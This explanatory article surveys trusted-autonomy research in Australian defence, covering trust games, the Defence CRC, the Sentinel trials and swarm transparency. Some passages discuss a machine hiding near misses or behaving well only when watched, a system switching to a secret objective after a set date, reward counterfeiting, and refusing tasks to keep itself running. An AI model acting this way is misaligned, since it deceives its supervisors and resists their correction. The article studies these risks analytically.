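# Trusted autonomy in Australian defence research

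## What is trusted autonomy, and why did Australian Defence take it up?

Trusted autonomy is the study of machines that act on their own and of when people should entrust them with important tasks. In Australia, the field developed in the mid-2010s through a group around Hussein Abbass at the University of New South Wales in Canberra and through the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), the research arm of the Department of Defence. From 2018, the department also funded a Brisbane-based company, the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (the Defence CRC), to turn research into equipment.

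Shephard Media's *Austal completes autonomy trials with former Royal Australian Navy patrol boat* describes how the shipbuilder Austal let software navigate and control *Sentinel*, a retired 57-metre navy patrol boat, off Western Australia in March and April 2024. The centre helped to test the boat. Defense Mirror's *Austal Tests Autonomous Patrol Boat for Australian Navy* reports that a small party stayed aboard to step in if anything unforeseen happened. If the boat were three hundred miles out with nobody aboard and the radio link failed, the person ashore who gave it a task could no longer correct it. It might meet a storm, a fishing fleet or a warship jamming its signals, and its software would determine whether it turned back, waited or carried on. Whoever sent the boat would have accepted the consequences of those choices before knowing what they would be. This literature calls that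 trust, which it defines as a truster's willingness to delegate a task and so become vulnerable to the trustee's failure.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, belongs to the machine. It consists of the properties, such as competence and integrity, that make trust in the machine well founded. A commander can trust a bad machine or decline to use a good one. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, the introduction to a book of the same name, describe trustworthiness as necessary but not sufficient for people to trust autonomous agents with work in complex environments. Because people can trust untrustworthy machines, trustworthiness is necessary only for well-founded trust.

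A machine can run without a driver and still be automated rather than autonomous. An automated machine carries out tasks whose conditions and responses somebody specified in advance, while an autonomous agent can choose its own actions towards a goal in conditions that nobody fully specified. Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, based a 2016 presentation on this distinction. He showed the container terminal at Port Botany, Rio Tinto's driverless mine trucks and the ScanEagle drones that flew 6,200 missions in Afghanistan, and classed them all as automation. He explained the lack of autonomous systems in Defence operations by saying that military environments are complex and contested, that the consequences of errors there are too serious for automation, and that more of the same would not change the result. His cautionary examples included New York on 11 September 2001,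 where everything had turned grey, a Hyundai contest for self-driving cars that was called off in bad weather, and Germany's Euro Hawk drone, which was cancelled in 2013 because nobody could verify it for commercial airspace.

Bad weather and grey streets are problems for the machine because its designers did not plan for them. Euro Hawk's problem was insufficient evidence of safety, since a drone might fly well and a regulator still have no grounds for letting it share airspace with airliners.

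The phrase "trusted autonomy" has two senses. In Abbass's theory, it means the delegation of risky tasks between two autonomous agents, so the human and the machine would have to trust each other. In Defence usage, it mostly means autonomous systems backed by evidence that they can be relied on. Defence Science and Technology Group's brochure *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program* promises "reliable, dependable and resilient autonomous technologies" of high integrity, all properties that engineers can test. *Sentinel* is a party to an agreement in Abbass's sense, but equipment with documented test results in the Defence sense.

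### Commanding by intent

Armies had to deal with unreliable communications long before they had robots. A commander cannot see what each subordinate sees, and messages arrive late or never. Western armies, including Australia's, respond with mission command, in which the commander states the intent and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. For example, a captain might be ordered to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross by dawn. If the convoy goes another way, a captain who learns of this can give up the bridge and still serve the intent, whereas one who was told only to hold the bridge would stay there. Mission command is demanding for both sides, because the commander has to predict roughly how the subordinate will interpret the intent and remains answerable for the result.

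Abbass and colleagues propose "mission command" of machines on the same pattern. One agent expresses an intent, and the other replies with a capability, such as a plan. A person who works with intents and plans does not have to approve every action, as a human *in* the loop does. That person can be *on* the loop instead, supervising and stepping in when necessary, and can therefore look after more machines. A machine's behaviour may be complex and hard to explain, while the goal that drives it may be simple, so a supervisor who knows the goal has a firmer basis for trusting the machine.

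The proposal also has to allow for machines that refuse orders. The book's chapter on goal reasoning, which concerns software that revises its goals when something unexpected happens, touches on "rebellion", the term it uses for a machine declining a goal it has been given. Abbass and colleagues consider this an important requirement for trust when the machine is aware that a critical condition, such as the action being legal, is not met. Human subordinates also have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. But a machine that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake.

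The book's account rests on a small theory of action from earlier work on command and control by Scholz and D. A. Lambert. An agent uses *capability* to achieve *intent*, given *awareness*. Capability is anything that changes the agent's awareness of the world, usually by changing the world. The agent chooses a capability to narrow the gap between what it is aware of and what it intends. For example, a survey boat intends to have a complete chart of a strait and is aware that a third of the chart is blank. It picks the leg that will fill in most of the blank, sails it, and compares the chart with its intent again.

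A thermostat runs much the same loop, so the triad alone cannot distinguish autonomy from automation. The introduction adds two conditions. An autonomous agent must persist through the hardships of its environment, which rules out an agent whose first action destroys it. The environment must also contain real uncertainty, because fairly simple automation is enough without it.

The idea continued after the book. In *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, slides from his time as chief executive of the Defence CRC, Scholz (2021) described a "common control" system in which commanders task machines in a shared language and software offers courses of action in return. One sample order is to distract an enemy missile battery, which leaves the method to the machine, while another keeps the decision with the person by authorising immediate fire on a particular target.

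In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy", the scales engineers had long used to rank machines from full human control to none. In the passage that Abbass and colleagues quote, the board reasons that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that the software embodies limits on what people have delegated to it. On this view, autonomy is not an intrinsic property of a vehicle, and designers should think in terms of "human-system collaboration". For example, a ship's autopilot moves the rudder freely but doesn't choose the destination. A single number for its "level" wouldn't show the captain which decisions have been delegated to it.

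Abbass and colleagues replace the old scale with a path to maturity, borrowed from Stephen Covey's popular psychology, that runs from dependence through independence to interdependence. Development can also go wrong and lead to co-dependence, where harm to one agent spreads to the others. An interdependent machine that loses communication falls back on independence, as the boat with the dead radio does. This is hard to reconcile with the board's claim about supervision, since nobody is supervising that boat in any ordinary sense. The two views are compatible only if the limits written into the software before departure count as supervision, in which case most of the work of deciding whether to trust the boat has to happen before it sails.

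### From internet agents to a research programme

The term "trusted autonomy" came from outside the military. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, credit it to Huhns and Buell, who used it in 2002 for software agents on the internet. Huhns and Buell equated trusted autonomy with "trustworthy systems" and looked for the basis of trust in the agents' design. In their view, agents should represent systems abstractly enough to understand one another, manage their interactions, and make their ethics and philosophy transparent. Agents also had to deal with the credibility of information and the reputation of its source.

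Abbass's group found this too narrow because it covered only internet agents and assumed that a computer could compute trust. The group wanted a definition that would apply between two people, two machines, or a person and a machine, so it shifted the focus from the properties of a system to the relation between agents. Defence's later usage mostly returned to the properties of a system. A programme concerned with whether a system is reliable and dependable is closer to Huhns and Buell's "trustworthy systems" than to the group's theory.

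DST Group meanwhile had its own programme, the Tyche Strategic Research Initiative. Zelinsky called uncertainty "a fundamental limitation" on the use of autonomous machines in core Defence operations. Tyche was to put Australia among the world's top five in the science of trusted autonomous systems within seven years, but Zelinsky's slides don't explain how the ranking would be measured, so the goal is hard to check. The research covered long-range solo missions, teams of machines that repair themselves and cooperate, and better awareness and execution of missions.

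Defence also had military reasons for pursuing autonomy. Potential adversaries were building networks of sensors and missiles, and the United States planned to offset them partly with uncrewed systems. In its *Tier 2 Priority* statement on the subject, Defence Science and Technology Group hoped for persistent surveillance and better decisions in contested environments, with less risk to personnel and expensive platforms. Scholz later described the intended force as "smart, small and many", working alongside the "complex, large and few" crewed ships and aircraft. A force of many cheap machines cannot have an attentive operator for each one, so some decisions have to be delegated to the machines.

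Abbass edited the 2018 book with Scholz and Darryn Reid, both then of DST Group, bringing the academic and military researchers together. The first part, on autonomy, begins with a mathematical model of a single ideal agent that maximises reward, which no computer can fully run, and moves on to planning, teams, swarms and games. In the second part, on trust, Abbass and colleagues reversed the usual order. Most researchers begin with trust between people and ask how much of it carries over to machines. The editors argue that this works when the aim is to get people to accept a machine, but falls short when both parties are autonomous, because the machine must then evaluate trust too, and nobody should assume that it will do so as a human does.

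The third part combines the two subjects, and its chapters take conflicting views. Selmer Bringsjord and a co-author prove, under formal assumptions, that an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed rational observer. They conclude that such machines need legal and ethical limits, as people do. A chapter on military command treats autonomous systems as tools whose loss costs only money, and suggests they could help avoid the aggressive choices of stressed humans. That view is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the machine is a partner that must itself learn to trust. A chapter on spacecraft identifies the main barrier as verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification suits the real task. Euro Hawk raised the same concern.

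### The Defence CRC

Australia's Cooperative Research Centres have brought companies together with universities and public laboratories since 1990. On 6 July 2017 the Minister for Defence Industry, Christopher Pyne, announced the first one built around Defence's needs. Defence Science and Technology Group's *$50 million for industry and Defence to work together* (2017) records his reasoning, which was also Zelinsky's, that robots in factories and mines work well in controlled environments but do not suit the uncertain situations in which Defence operates. The centre would receive A$8 million a year, up to a total of A$50 million over seven years. Queensland matched the sum in cash and in kind and won the headquarters.

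The Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists the founding members as BAE Systems Australia, the munitions and technology firm DefendTex, RMIT University, and DST Group on behalf of the department. Thales Australia was to lead the first maritime project, BAE Systems the first land project, and Lockheed Martin the first air and space project. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2018), the formal launch took place in Brisbane on 23 May 2018, at a robotics conference that Zelinsky convened.

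The scheme's rules probably shaped what "trusted" meant within it as much as any theory did. Companies led every project and generally kept the intellectual property, while Defence took a royalty-free licence for research. A company in that position wants to get its product certified and sold, and it needs evidence to do so.

By 2021 Scholz reported 14 projects, two "common good" activities meant for the whole sector, and total commitments of more than A$250 million. He also reported a successful external review. Its chair, the former Chief Scientist Ian Chubb, had sat on the expert panel that helped to shape the centre in 2017, so the review was not wholly independent. In 2024 the centre reported 23 projects and the same two activities, in an account that Defence Connect carried. The figures are the centre's own, and they count projects delivered, not equipment in service.

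The projects varied. The centre worked with Thales to develop teams of underwater and surface vehicles to clear mines before an amphibious landing. BAE Systems worked for four years on software to let several uncrewed ground vehicles carry out a mission together while spotting and evading threats. Consunet, a smaller Australian firm, used machine learning to allocate radio frequencies in crowded or hostile conditions, and Lockheed Martin drew on its work for the air force's battle management system. The radio frequency project is relevant to the lost link because a team of people and machines depends on its communications. Another project produced Athena AI, a vision system that supports decisions.

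The common-good activities covered ethics, law and assurance. Assurance means producing and reviewing evidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Glen Schafer, who followed Scholz as chief executive, explained in the Defence Connect account that these activities were needed because the centre had struggled with a lack of established, fit-for-purpose requirements for assurance and accreditation. Companies could build the machines faster than anyone could define the evidence needed to show they were fit to use.

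The centre often went by TAS, initials it shares with Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a separate venture of the public funder UK Research and Innovation. The British programme is worth £33 million, according to *Annual Reports*, the web page of its security branch, TAS-S.

It is only partly clear what happened to the Australian centre after 2024. *Grant Award View* (2020), on the government's grants register GrantConnect, lists the core Defence grant as running from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024 and worth A$55 million including tax. The scheme allowed one extension of up to three years, but the register lists none. The company could take other money, so it may have continued after the grant ended. An undated Queensland Government directory entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, lists it under a new name without "Defence CRC". Defence does not appear to have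 announced either a closure or a continuation.

In August 2026 the government established what it calls the nation's first Defence Research Centre, but its subject is operational energy, and *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026) does not link it to the older body. Plans for the software that steered *Sentinel* are clearer. In November 2025 a company representative told Rahmat (2025), in *Australia to equip Evolved Cape-class vessel with GAMA autonomous system*, that a navy patrol boat in production would enter sea trials in 2026, while the autonomy system underwent trials onshore. Boats able to sail without a crew would come later, if those trials went well.

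## What does it take for a person and a machine to trust each other?

Abbass's group began its theory with trust between people, which it described in a 2015 paper as a social contract. One agent, the truster, delegates a task and risks the other proving untrustworthy. The other, the trustee, accepts the task and so promises, openly or tacitly, to deserve the trust. A captain who hands a ship to a harbour pilot makes such a contract. The level of trust depends on the stakes as well as on the pilot. If the captain thinks the pilot superb but only lets him steer across an empty bay, the group would call that a low level of trust in a very trustworthy person.

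The group argues that a machine in the pilot's place could not be party to such a contract unless it had its own understanding of trust. Someone who relies on a machine without that understanding has only *confidence* in its performance. When the machine fails, people blame its manufacturer, because the machine had no choice. By this test, the trials of *Sentinel* could give the navy trust in Austal but only confidence in the boat. Most of what Defence calls trusted autonomy would also count as confidence. The group accepts that other researchers may see both cases as forms of trust.

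### Accepting and refusing a task

Trust also needs autonomy, which the group defines as the freedom to make decisions according to one's own laws and values, within the constraints of the environment and sometimes in spite of them. In "responsible autonomy", one agent consciously delegates a task to another, or to itself, and both carry some responsibility. The delegator must make sure that the delegate can do the task, and the delegate must be open about what it can do. The delegate must also be free to accept or reject the task, because if a machine accepts every task, the delegator learns nothing from its acceptance.

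In the formal definition of trusted autonomy, one autonomous agent hands a task to another, or takes it on itself, and accepts the resulting vulnerability. That vulnerability must be real, and the delegator must act deliberately and of its own free will. A broader definition describes trusted autonomy as the ability to form teams of people and machines that knowingly delegate risky tasks among their members.

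If the delegator already knows that the delegate can do the task, most of the risk is that the delegate will choose not to do it or that circumstances will prevent it.

A trustee that can refuse a task needs grounds for accepting it, so it must also trust the truster. It may suspect that the task is a trick to keep it busy or weaken it. If it accepts anyway, it risks its time and effort on the truster's good faith and becomes a truster itself. Abbass and colleagues treat the two directions of trust as separate relations, although a decision in one may affect the other. Such suspicion is reasonable in war, where an order for an uncrewed boat to leave its patrol area might come from its commander or from an enemy imitating the commander's signal. Encryption can help establish who sent the order, but not whether a tired commander entered the wrong coordinates, and a machine that could weigh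 that possibility would be deciding how far to trust a person.

### The trust game

The group also modelled trust as a two-player game. The truster chooses whether to trust. If it does, the trustee either reciprocates, by doing the task faithfully, or defects.

| Truster's choice | Trustee's choice | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not trust | None | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts | Reciprocates | G | Z |
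| Trusts | Defects | −R | W |

G is above zero, and the group calls it the truster's temptation to trust. W is larger than Z, so in a single round the trustee always does better by defecting. The group calls the difference, W − Z, the trustee's temptation to defect.

Suppose that G = 4, Z = 3, R = 5 and W = 6. A trustee that will play only once defects, because it gets 6 by defecting and only 3 by reciprocating. The truster foresees this and withholds trust to avoid losing 5. Both end up with 0, although reciprocated trust would have given the truster 4 and the trustee 3.

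However, trusters are rarely certain that the trustee will defect. If the trustee reciprocates with probability p, trusting yields pG − (1 − p)R on average, where G is the gain from reciprocated trust and R is the loss from defection. This is above zero when p is greater than R/(G + R). Abbass and colleagues do not give this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs and is 5/9 here, or about 56 per cent. *On TRUST in Humans and Machines*, a set of slides by Abbass, gives a dollar version in which the truster gets $10 for holding back, $70 if the trustee is faithful and nothing if the trustee defects. The threshold is then one in seven, so trusting even a fairly dubious partner would be worthwhile on average.

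The calculation assumes that the truster cares only about the average outcome. A commander who could not risk losing the boat would want better odds. The calculation also does not distinguish incompetence from treachery, because every trustee in the game is either faithful or treacherous. Many machines fail people because they cannot do the task, and the truster loses 5 whether the cause is incompetence or treachery.

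Repeated tasks give the trustee a reason to stay faithful. If the truster never again trusts a trustee that has defected, the trustee can earn 6 once by defecting or 3 on every task by staying faithful. With these payoffs, staying faithful earns more on average if the chance of another task after each one is greater than one half. A machine on a one-way mission lacks this incentive because it has no further tasks to lose.

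*The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2018) extended the trust game to any number of players. Each player chooses whether to be a truster or a trustee, and whether to be trustworthy. Every truster pays in the same stake, and the trustees share the pot equally. A trustworthy trustee returns R1 times its share to the trusters and keeps the same amount. An untrustworthy one keeps R2 times its share and returns nothing. R2 is larger than R1 but less than twice as large, so a trustee earns more by being untrustworthy, but the population as a whole earns less.

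One of the paper's examples uses the multipliers R1 = 6 and R2 = 8. With those multipliers, a stake of 1, nine trusters and one trustworthy trustee, each truster gains 5 and the trustee gains 54. Their total of 99 is the most ten players can produce. If the trustee cheats, it gets 72, each truster loses 1, and the total falls to 63.

To find out which strategies last, the three researchers used replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If even a tiny share of the players are untrustworthy at the start, the trusters die out. As long as there are trusters left to cheat, untrustworthy trustees earn more than trustworthy ones, so their numbers grow relative to them. Some trustworthy trustees survive, but only because nobody earns anything once the trusters have gone, which leaves no strategy with an advantage.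 Trust lasts only in a population that starts with no untrustworthy players. With R1 = 6, such a population settles at about 45 per cent trusters and 55 per cent trustworthy trustees.

Lim and Masuda (2023), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, object to two features of this model. Trusters cannot decline to invest, so the model cannot represent distrust. Players can also imitate anyone who earns more, whatever their role, so trusters turn into trustees until no trusters remain. When Lim and Masuda kept each player's role fixed and let trusters decline to invest, trust still failed to evolve without outside help, so the pessimistic result did not depend on those two features.

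They modelled help as an institution that collects fees from the players and pays out rewards. When it paid trusters generously for trusting and paid trustees nothing, everybody came to trust and every trustee cheated. Rewarding trustworthy trustees worked much better, provided that the rewards exceeded the extra profit from cheating. In the simplest version, with five players on each side and honest trustees earning 0.6 of what cheats earned, the reward had to be above 0.4. Smaller rewards for trustees led to endless cycles in which trust rose and collapsed. The models apply to machines only by analogy, since the players are self-interested imitators. Still, the results suggest that a military should reward suppliers for trustworthy machines, not just persuade its operators to trust them.

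### Does the machine need free will?

Abbass and colleagues call free will a necessary condition of both trust and autonomy, but it is not among their fifteen definitions. They also waver about its role. In one place they say that deciding to trust requires free will, and in another that an agent without it may be able to decide whether to trust but cannot be autonomous.

Their minimum standard is much lower, requiring only that the delegate can evaluate a task, accept it and communicate its ability to perform it. A delivery drone that compares the length of a trip with its battery charge and rejects trips it cannot finish comes close to meeting that standard, though it has no free will in any philosophical sense. The theory would lose little without the free will requirement.

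The demand that a machine have its own concept of trust is harder to dismiss, because a machine does need one to trust others, though not to be trusted. To judge whether an order is sound, or whether a teammate will do its part, a machine needs some representation of how reliable others are and of what it stands to lose. But a person who delegates a task to a machine is vulnerable to its failure whether or not the machine has such a concept, and the group began its account of trust with delegation and vulnerability.

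Like Abbass and colleagues, philosophers have traditionally distinguished trust from reliance. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018), a chapter in the book that Abbass edited, gives the example of a shelf. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but they do not trust it in the full sense, because it has no attitude towards what it does and cannot apologise for dropping the books. Devitt thinks autonomous systems may be a reason to reconsider this tradition. Ordinary usage may already have changed. Abbass and colleagues themselves cite a study by Jian and others in which people's perceptions of trust were the same for machines as for other people.

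### Earning trust and manufacturing it

In this theory, the trustee plays an active part. Abbass and colleagues ask whether an autonomous agent could be smart enough to make others trust it. It might *influence* them by acting on their attitudes or behaviour, or *shape* their environment. Influencing and shaping don't have to change anything. For example, an agent may use influence to preserve an opinion that a rival is trying to alter.

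Those definitions don't require honesty. The software on a patrol boat could influence its supervisor by reporting every near miss or by omitting them. It could also shape the supervisor's experience by choosing calm water whenever somebody was watching. Any of these might raise the supervisor's trust, but only reporting every near miss would help the software continue to deserve it.

"Trustworthiness" can mean the truster's opinion of a machine or a property of the machine itself. Singh and Mayer, who apply a model from organisational psychology to AI, treat it as the truster's evaluation of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. By that definition, a machine becomes more trustworthy when it fools its user into rating it more highly. If trustworthiness is a property of the machine, the deception doesn't increase it and only makes the user's trust less well founded. A theory that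 lets agents influence their trusters' opinions of them needs the second meaning.

Devitt's model divides trustworthiness into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). An autonomous boat that hid its near misses could be highly competent but would still fail on honesty. Devitt cites research on people suggesting that a single lapse of integrity can destroy trust in a way that a single incompetent act does not. The research also suggests that people generalise from a lapse of integrity to other areas of a relationship, whereas they judge competence task by task.

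People seem less forgiving of incompetence in machines than in humans. Devitt's examples are an image classifier that mistook wavy lines for a starfish and the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, which drew far more scrutiny than the crashes human drivers cause all the time. The trust required also depends on the stakes. As an illustration, Devitt suggests that a patient might need to trust a brain surgeon at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a shopper might need to trust a checkout clerk at only 0.65. If those figures were probabilities in the trust game, the patient could lose 99 times as much as they could gain, and the shopper a little under twice as much.

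Integrity is hard to test. Devitt imagines malevolent programmers who build a system that behaves perfectly until a set date and then switches to a secret objective. The example draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald examined so far is evidence that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with their being "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, the system's record before the set date would match that of a system with no secret objective. Abbass and colleagues reserve the highest trustworthiness for a trustee that stays faithful even when it has much to gain by defecting. Passing a test in which the machine has nothing to gain by defecting is therefore weak evidence of integrity.

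Devitt's answer is to ask whether the regulators, companies and operating teams behind the machine have earned trust. Integrity may then matter for the people but not for the system. This fits the group's remark that people blame the manufacturer, and it suits Defence, which can investigate a company more easily than a machine's motives. It works less well if honest makers build a machine that pursues something they did not intend.

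### Doubts from the 2018 book

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter examine that possibility in their chapter of the same book. According to the introduction by Abbass and colleagues, they ask whether anyone could trust an ideal reward-maximising agent that might modify itself or counterfeit its reward. Suppose designers reward a survey boat for each square kilometre it charts. If its software could write to the counter that records the area, it could score more by raising the number than by sailing. Yampolskiy (2014) compares this kind of behaviour to forging money. Money measures the value of goods and services, and a forger obtains it without producing either.

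In the trust game, a machine's designers choose its payoffs and could remove the dilemma by making Z larger than W. But an agent that can counterfeit its reward can raise W again itself. Self-modification creates a similar difficulty, because a truster may have evidence only about the program as it was before it rewrote itself. Everitt and Hutter also model the agent's death as a permanent state of zero reward, so an agent that expects positive reward has something to lose if its operators switch it off.

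No computer can fully run the ideal agent, so the analysis is a warning about where reward maximisation leads, not a forecast of how a particular boat will behave. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) sorts such failures by source, including badly specified rewards and conditions that differ from those in training, and describes ways to remove each source.

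Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu present a more sweeping theorem, that autonomous and creative machines tend to be untrustworthy. In their set-up, one agent has a goal and asks another to contribute an action, and the second agrees. The second agent is creative, in the sense that it may want to surprise its partner. It is also autonomous, which here means that it does whatever brings it the most utility, and that no computer can solve the general problem of working out what that is. Trust is judged by an ideal observer who knows what every agent believes and wants but cannot solve such problems either. The observer withholds trust because it cannot establish whether the second agent will do as it agreed or surprise its partner.

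The result is weaker than it sounds, because "untrustworthy" here means that the observer lacks grounds for trust, not that the agent tends to betray. In a demonstration with toy blocks, the observer trusted an agent under another's control when it could prove that the agent would make the requested move. It withheld trust when it no longer knew whether the agent thought the move necessary, because the proof then failed. The theorem also assumes that the relevant possibilities are equally likely and that the observer has no other rational basis for trust, such as a long record of good conduct. Even odds fall short of the 5/9 probability needed for trust in the worked game, but exceed the one in seven needed in Abbass's dollar version. The two researchers call their own theorem naive and expect sceptics to find its assumptions ad hoc.

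In another chapter, Ron Sun identifies a basis for trust that the theorem leaves out. Sun argues, in Abbass and colleagues' summary, that an agent that understands another's motivation can predict the other's behaviour even when nobody can predict the environment. Kathryn Merrick and her co-authors note, however, that agents with different past experiences may behave differently. What a crew has learned about one curious, self-motivated boat may therefore not apply to another of the same design.

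These doubts become practical when a machine can refuse a task. Benjamin Johnson and colleagues' chapter on goal reasoning raises the possibility of machine "rebellion", and the 2015 definition of responsible autonomy requires the ability to refuse in any delegation. Refusal can be useful even when nothing unlawful is at stake. Suppose again that G = 4 and R = 5, and that a machine would fail at four tasks in ten. A truster who delegates everything gains an average of 0.4 per task. If the machine recognises and refuses half of the tasks it would fail, the average rises to 1.4. If it also wrongly refuses one in ten of the tasks it could have done, the average is still 1.16.

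Those figures are based on the assumption that the machine refuses for the truster's sake. A machine might also refuse in order to protect its reward or keep itself running, and a supervisor ashore might not be able to tell the difference. The supervisor would have to trust the machine's reasoning about goals as well as its ability to achieve them.

People would face the same problem if machines gave the orders. Devitt imagines an autonomous system commanding a platoon. It sends soldiers somewhere for reasons they cannot understand, at what seems unnecessary risk to their own lives or to civilians. Devitt thinks the soldiers ought not to trust the machine in such a case, even if it makes better decisions than any human commander. Devitt also hypothesises that trust rises with a machine's competence up to the human level, then falls as people stop understanding what it does. This hypothesis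 still needs testing.

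## Does making a machine more transparent help people rely on it well?

Devitt hypothesises that people trust a machine less once they stop understanding it. If so, designers could increase trust by making the machine more transparent, so that a person can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. But more trust is an improvement only if the machine deserves it. A better aim is calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is.

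The idea goes back to B. M. Muir's 1987 article on the design of decision aids. As Abbass and colleagues present it, Muir's formula for trust adds three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities where the user cannot judge its competence. In a plain sum, enough competence could outweigh any doubt about responsibility. Abbass and colleagues changed the formula so that context affects how the expectations combine. An operator might then trust a boat in an empty bay but distrust it where an enemy is jamming its signals.

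Muir thought designers could help users calibrate their trust in a machine by training them, showing them the machine's record and intentions, and giving them plenty of practice with it. Users should also be able to see what performance counts as acceptable and adjust their own standard. If their trust was still badly calibrated, somebody should find out which expectation was wrong. An operator who thinks a drone performs poorly may need to see its test results, but more test results won't help one who suspects the supplier of hiding faults.

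Muir also wanted users to choose which tasks to hand over, so that they would feel in control. Studies of automation found that people's performance declined rapidly when a machine did a whole task and they only watched for failures. Engineers responded with adaptive automation, which keeps operators involved by giving them small manual tasks from time to time.

### Misuse and disuse

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Abbass and colleagues set out both errors in a table that compares the machine with a person doing the same task by hand.

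| | Person trusts the machine | Person distrusts the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine does better than the person | Proper reliance | Disuse |
| Machine does worse than the person | Misuse | Self-reliance |

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) says that trust guides reliance on a machine but does not completely determine it. The table does not distinguish between the two. An overworked captain, for example, may leave on an autopilot they distrust because nobody else is free to steer. To find out whether transparency helps, researchers therefore have to measure what people do with good and bad machines, as well as how much they say they trust them.

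Abbass and colleagues derived the table from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless somebody had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

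In the experiments Abbass and colleagues describe, disuse disappeared among participants who received continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own, even though they never saw its individual decisions. This finding applies to aids that outperformed their users, so it doesn't show whether the same feedback would stop people misusing a worse one.

The experimenters could give this kind of feedback because they knew which slides contained a soldier. This is hard to do in war, where an operator who sends a drone over a wood may never learn that it missed a soldier. A machine can give an explanation immediately, whether or not anybody can check the result.

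A reassuring explanation may achieve nothing overall. In an invented example, an operator working alone judges 80 per cent of slides correctly, a good aid 90 per cent and a poor aid 70 per cent. If the operator follows the aid on a random half of the slides, the scores are 85 per cent with the good aid and 75 with the poor one. If an explanation raises reliance to 80 per cent of the slides whatever the aid's quality, the scores become 88 and 72. With equal numbers of good and poor aids, the average stays at 80 per cent, because more misuse of the poor aids cancels out the benefit of less disuse of the good ones. An operator with calibrated trust would follow only the good aid, scoring 90 per cent with it and 80 with the poor one.

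An explanation could do more if it told the operator when to expect errors. Suppose that half the slides show open ground, where the poor aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and half show woodland, where it is right only 45 per cent of the time. An operator who used the aid only on open ground would score 87.5 per cent, better than the operator or the aid alone. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study learned why their aid might err, yet some still relied on it too much. However, these were students judging photographs, and they received a general account of the aid's weaknesses rather than a reason for each decision.

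### Explaining a swarm

Operators need more help when they supervise a swarm, a large group of machines whose coordinated behaviour comes from simple rules each one follows. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of 55 articles selected from 143, identified trust and interface design among the main themes but found very little guidance for designers.

Researchers had been using "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) made transparency the overarching concept, with interpretability, explainability and predictability under it. They argue that transparency improves situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening, and so makes effective teamwork possible.

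*JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022) gives formal versions of these definitions. *Interpretability* means translating a statement from one language into another, such as from a string of numbers into English. *Explainability* means giving the reasons for a goal, behaviour or action. *Predictability* means projecting known facts onto new ones, so that teammates can prepare for what comes next.

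The three researchers show where each of these fits inside an agent, using the example of a robot sheepdog that herds a swarm of simpler agents, the "sheep". Suppose that an operator orders the dog to bring in a flock from the middle of a paddock while one sheep is astray near a corner. The dog works in stages:

- *Sensing* gives it its own position and those of the sheep and the goal.
- *Goal setting* takes the operator's order, though a more independent dog could set its own goal.
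- *Behaviour selection* compares the sheep's positions with a set radius around the flock's centre. One sheep is outside, so the dog must collect it before driving the flock.
- *Planning* turns "collect" into a series of velocities that take the dog around the flock without scattering it.
- *State updating* records where everyone ends up, which may differ from the plan because of terrain, weather or imprecise motors.

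When the dog runs away from the flock, the operator may suspect a fault. With explainability, the operator learns that the dog is going after a stray. With predictability, the operator also learns that the dog will soon push the stray towards the others. Interpretability puts this information into words, because the dog works in velocities and a long stream of them would overload a person. An operator who would otherwise have recalled the dog can now leave it alone.

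But if the dog had mistaken a rock for a sheep, it would send the same reassuring message. The explanation would accurately describe the dog's reasoning and still encourage misuse. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet set this problem aside by assuming that the dog has complete and accurate information.

One formal definition treats transparency as a function that sets how much interpretability, explainability and predictability one agent shows another. Some selection is unavoidable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of human-swarm teams in emergencies, warns that raw transparency can overwhelm operators and recommends brief explanations suited to their role and timed to their needs. But a machine that selects what to explain can also leave out information such as its near misses. The study also calls for traceability, a tamper-proof record from which investigators can reconstruct a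 swarm's decisions. Investigators could compare that record with what the machine told the operator at the time.

Hepworth and colleagues' architecture is a proposal built from existing definitions, so it is not evidence that operators who use it rely on swarms more wisely. They cite separate work by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) on trust based on a swarm's reliability and trust based on its transparency. An operator can have one kind of trust without the other. For example, if a swarm often fails but reports its failures accurately, an operator may reasonably trust its reports and reject its plans.

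### One model to act and another to explain

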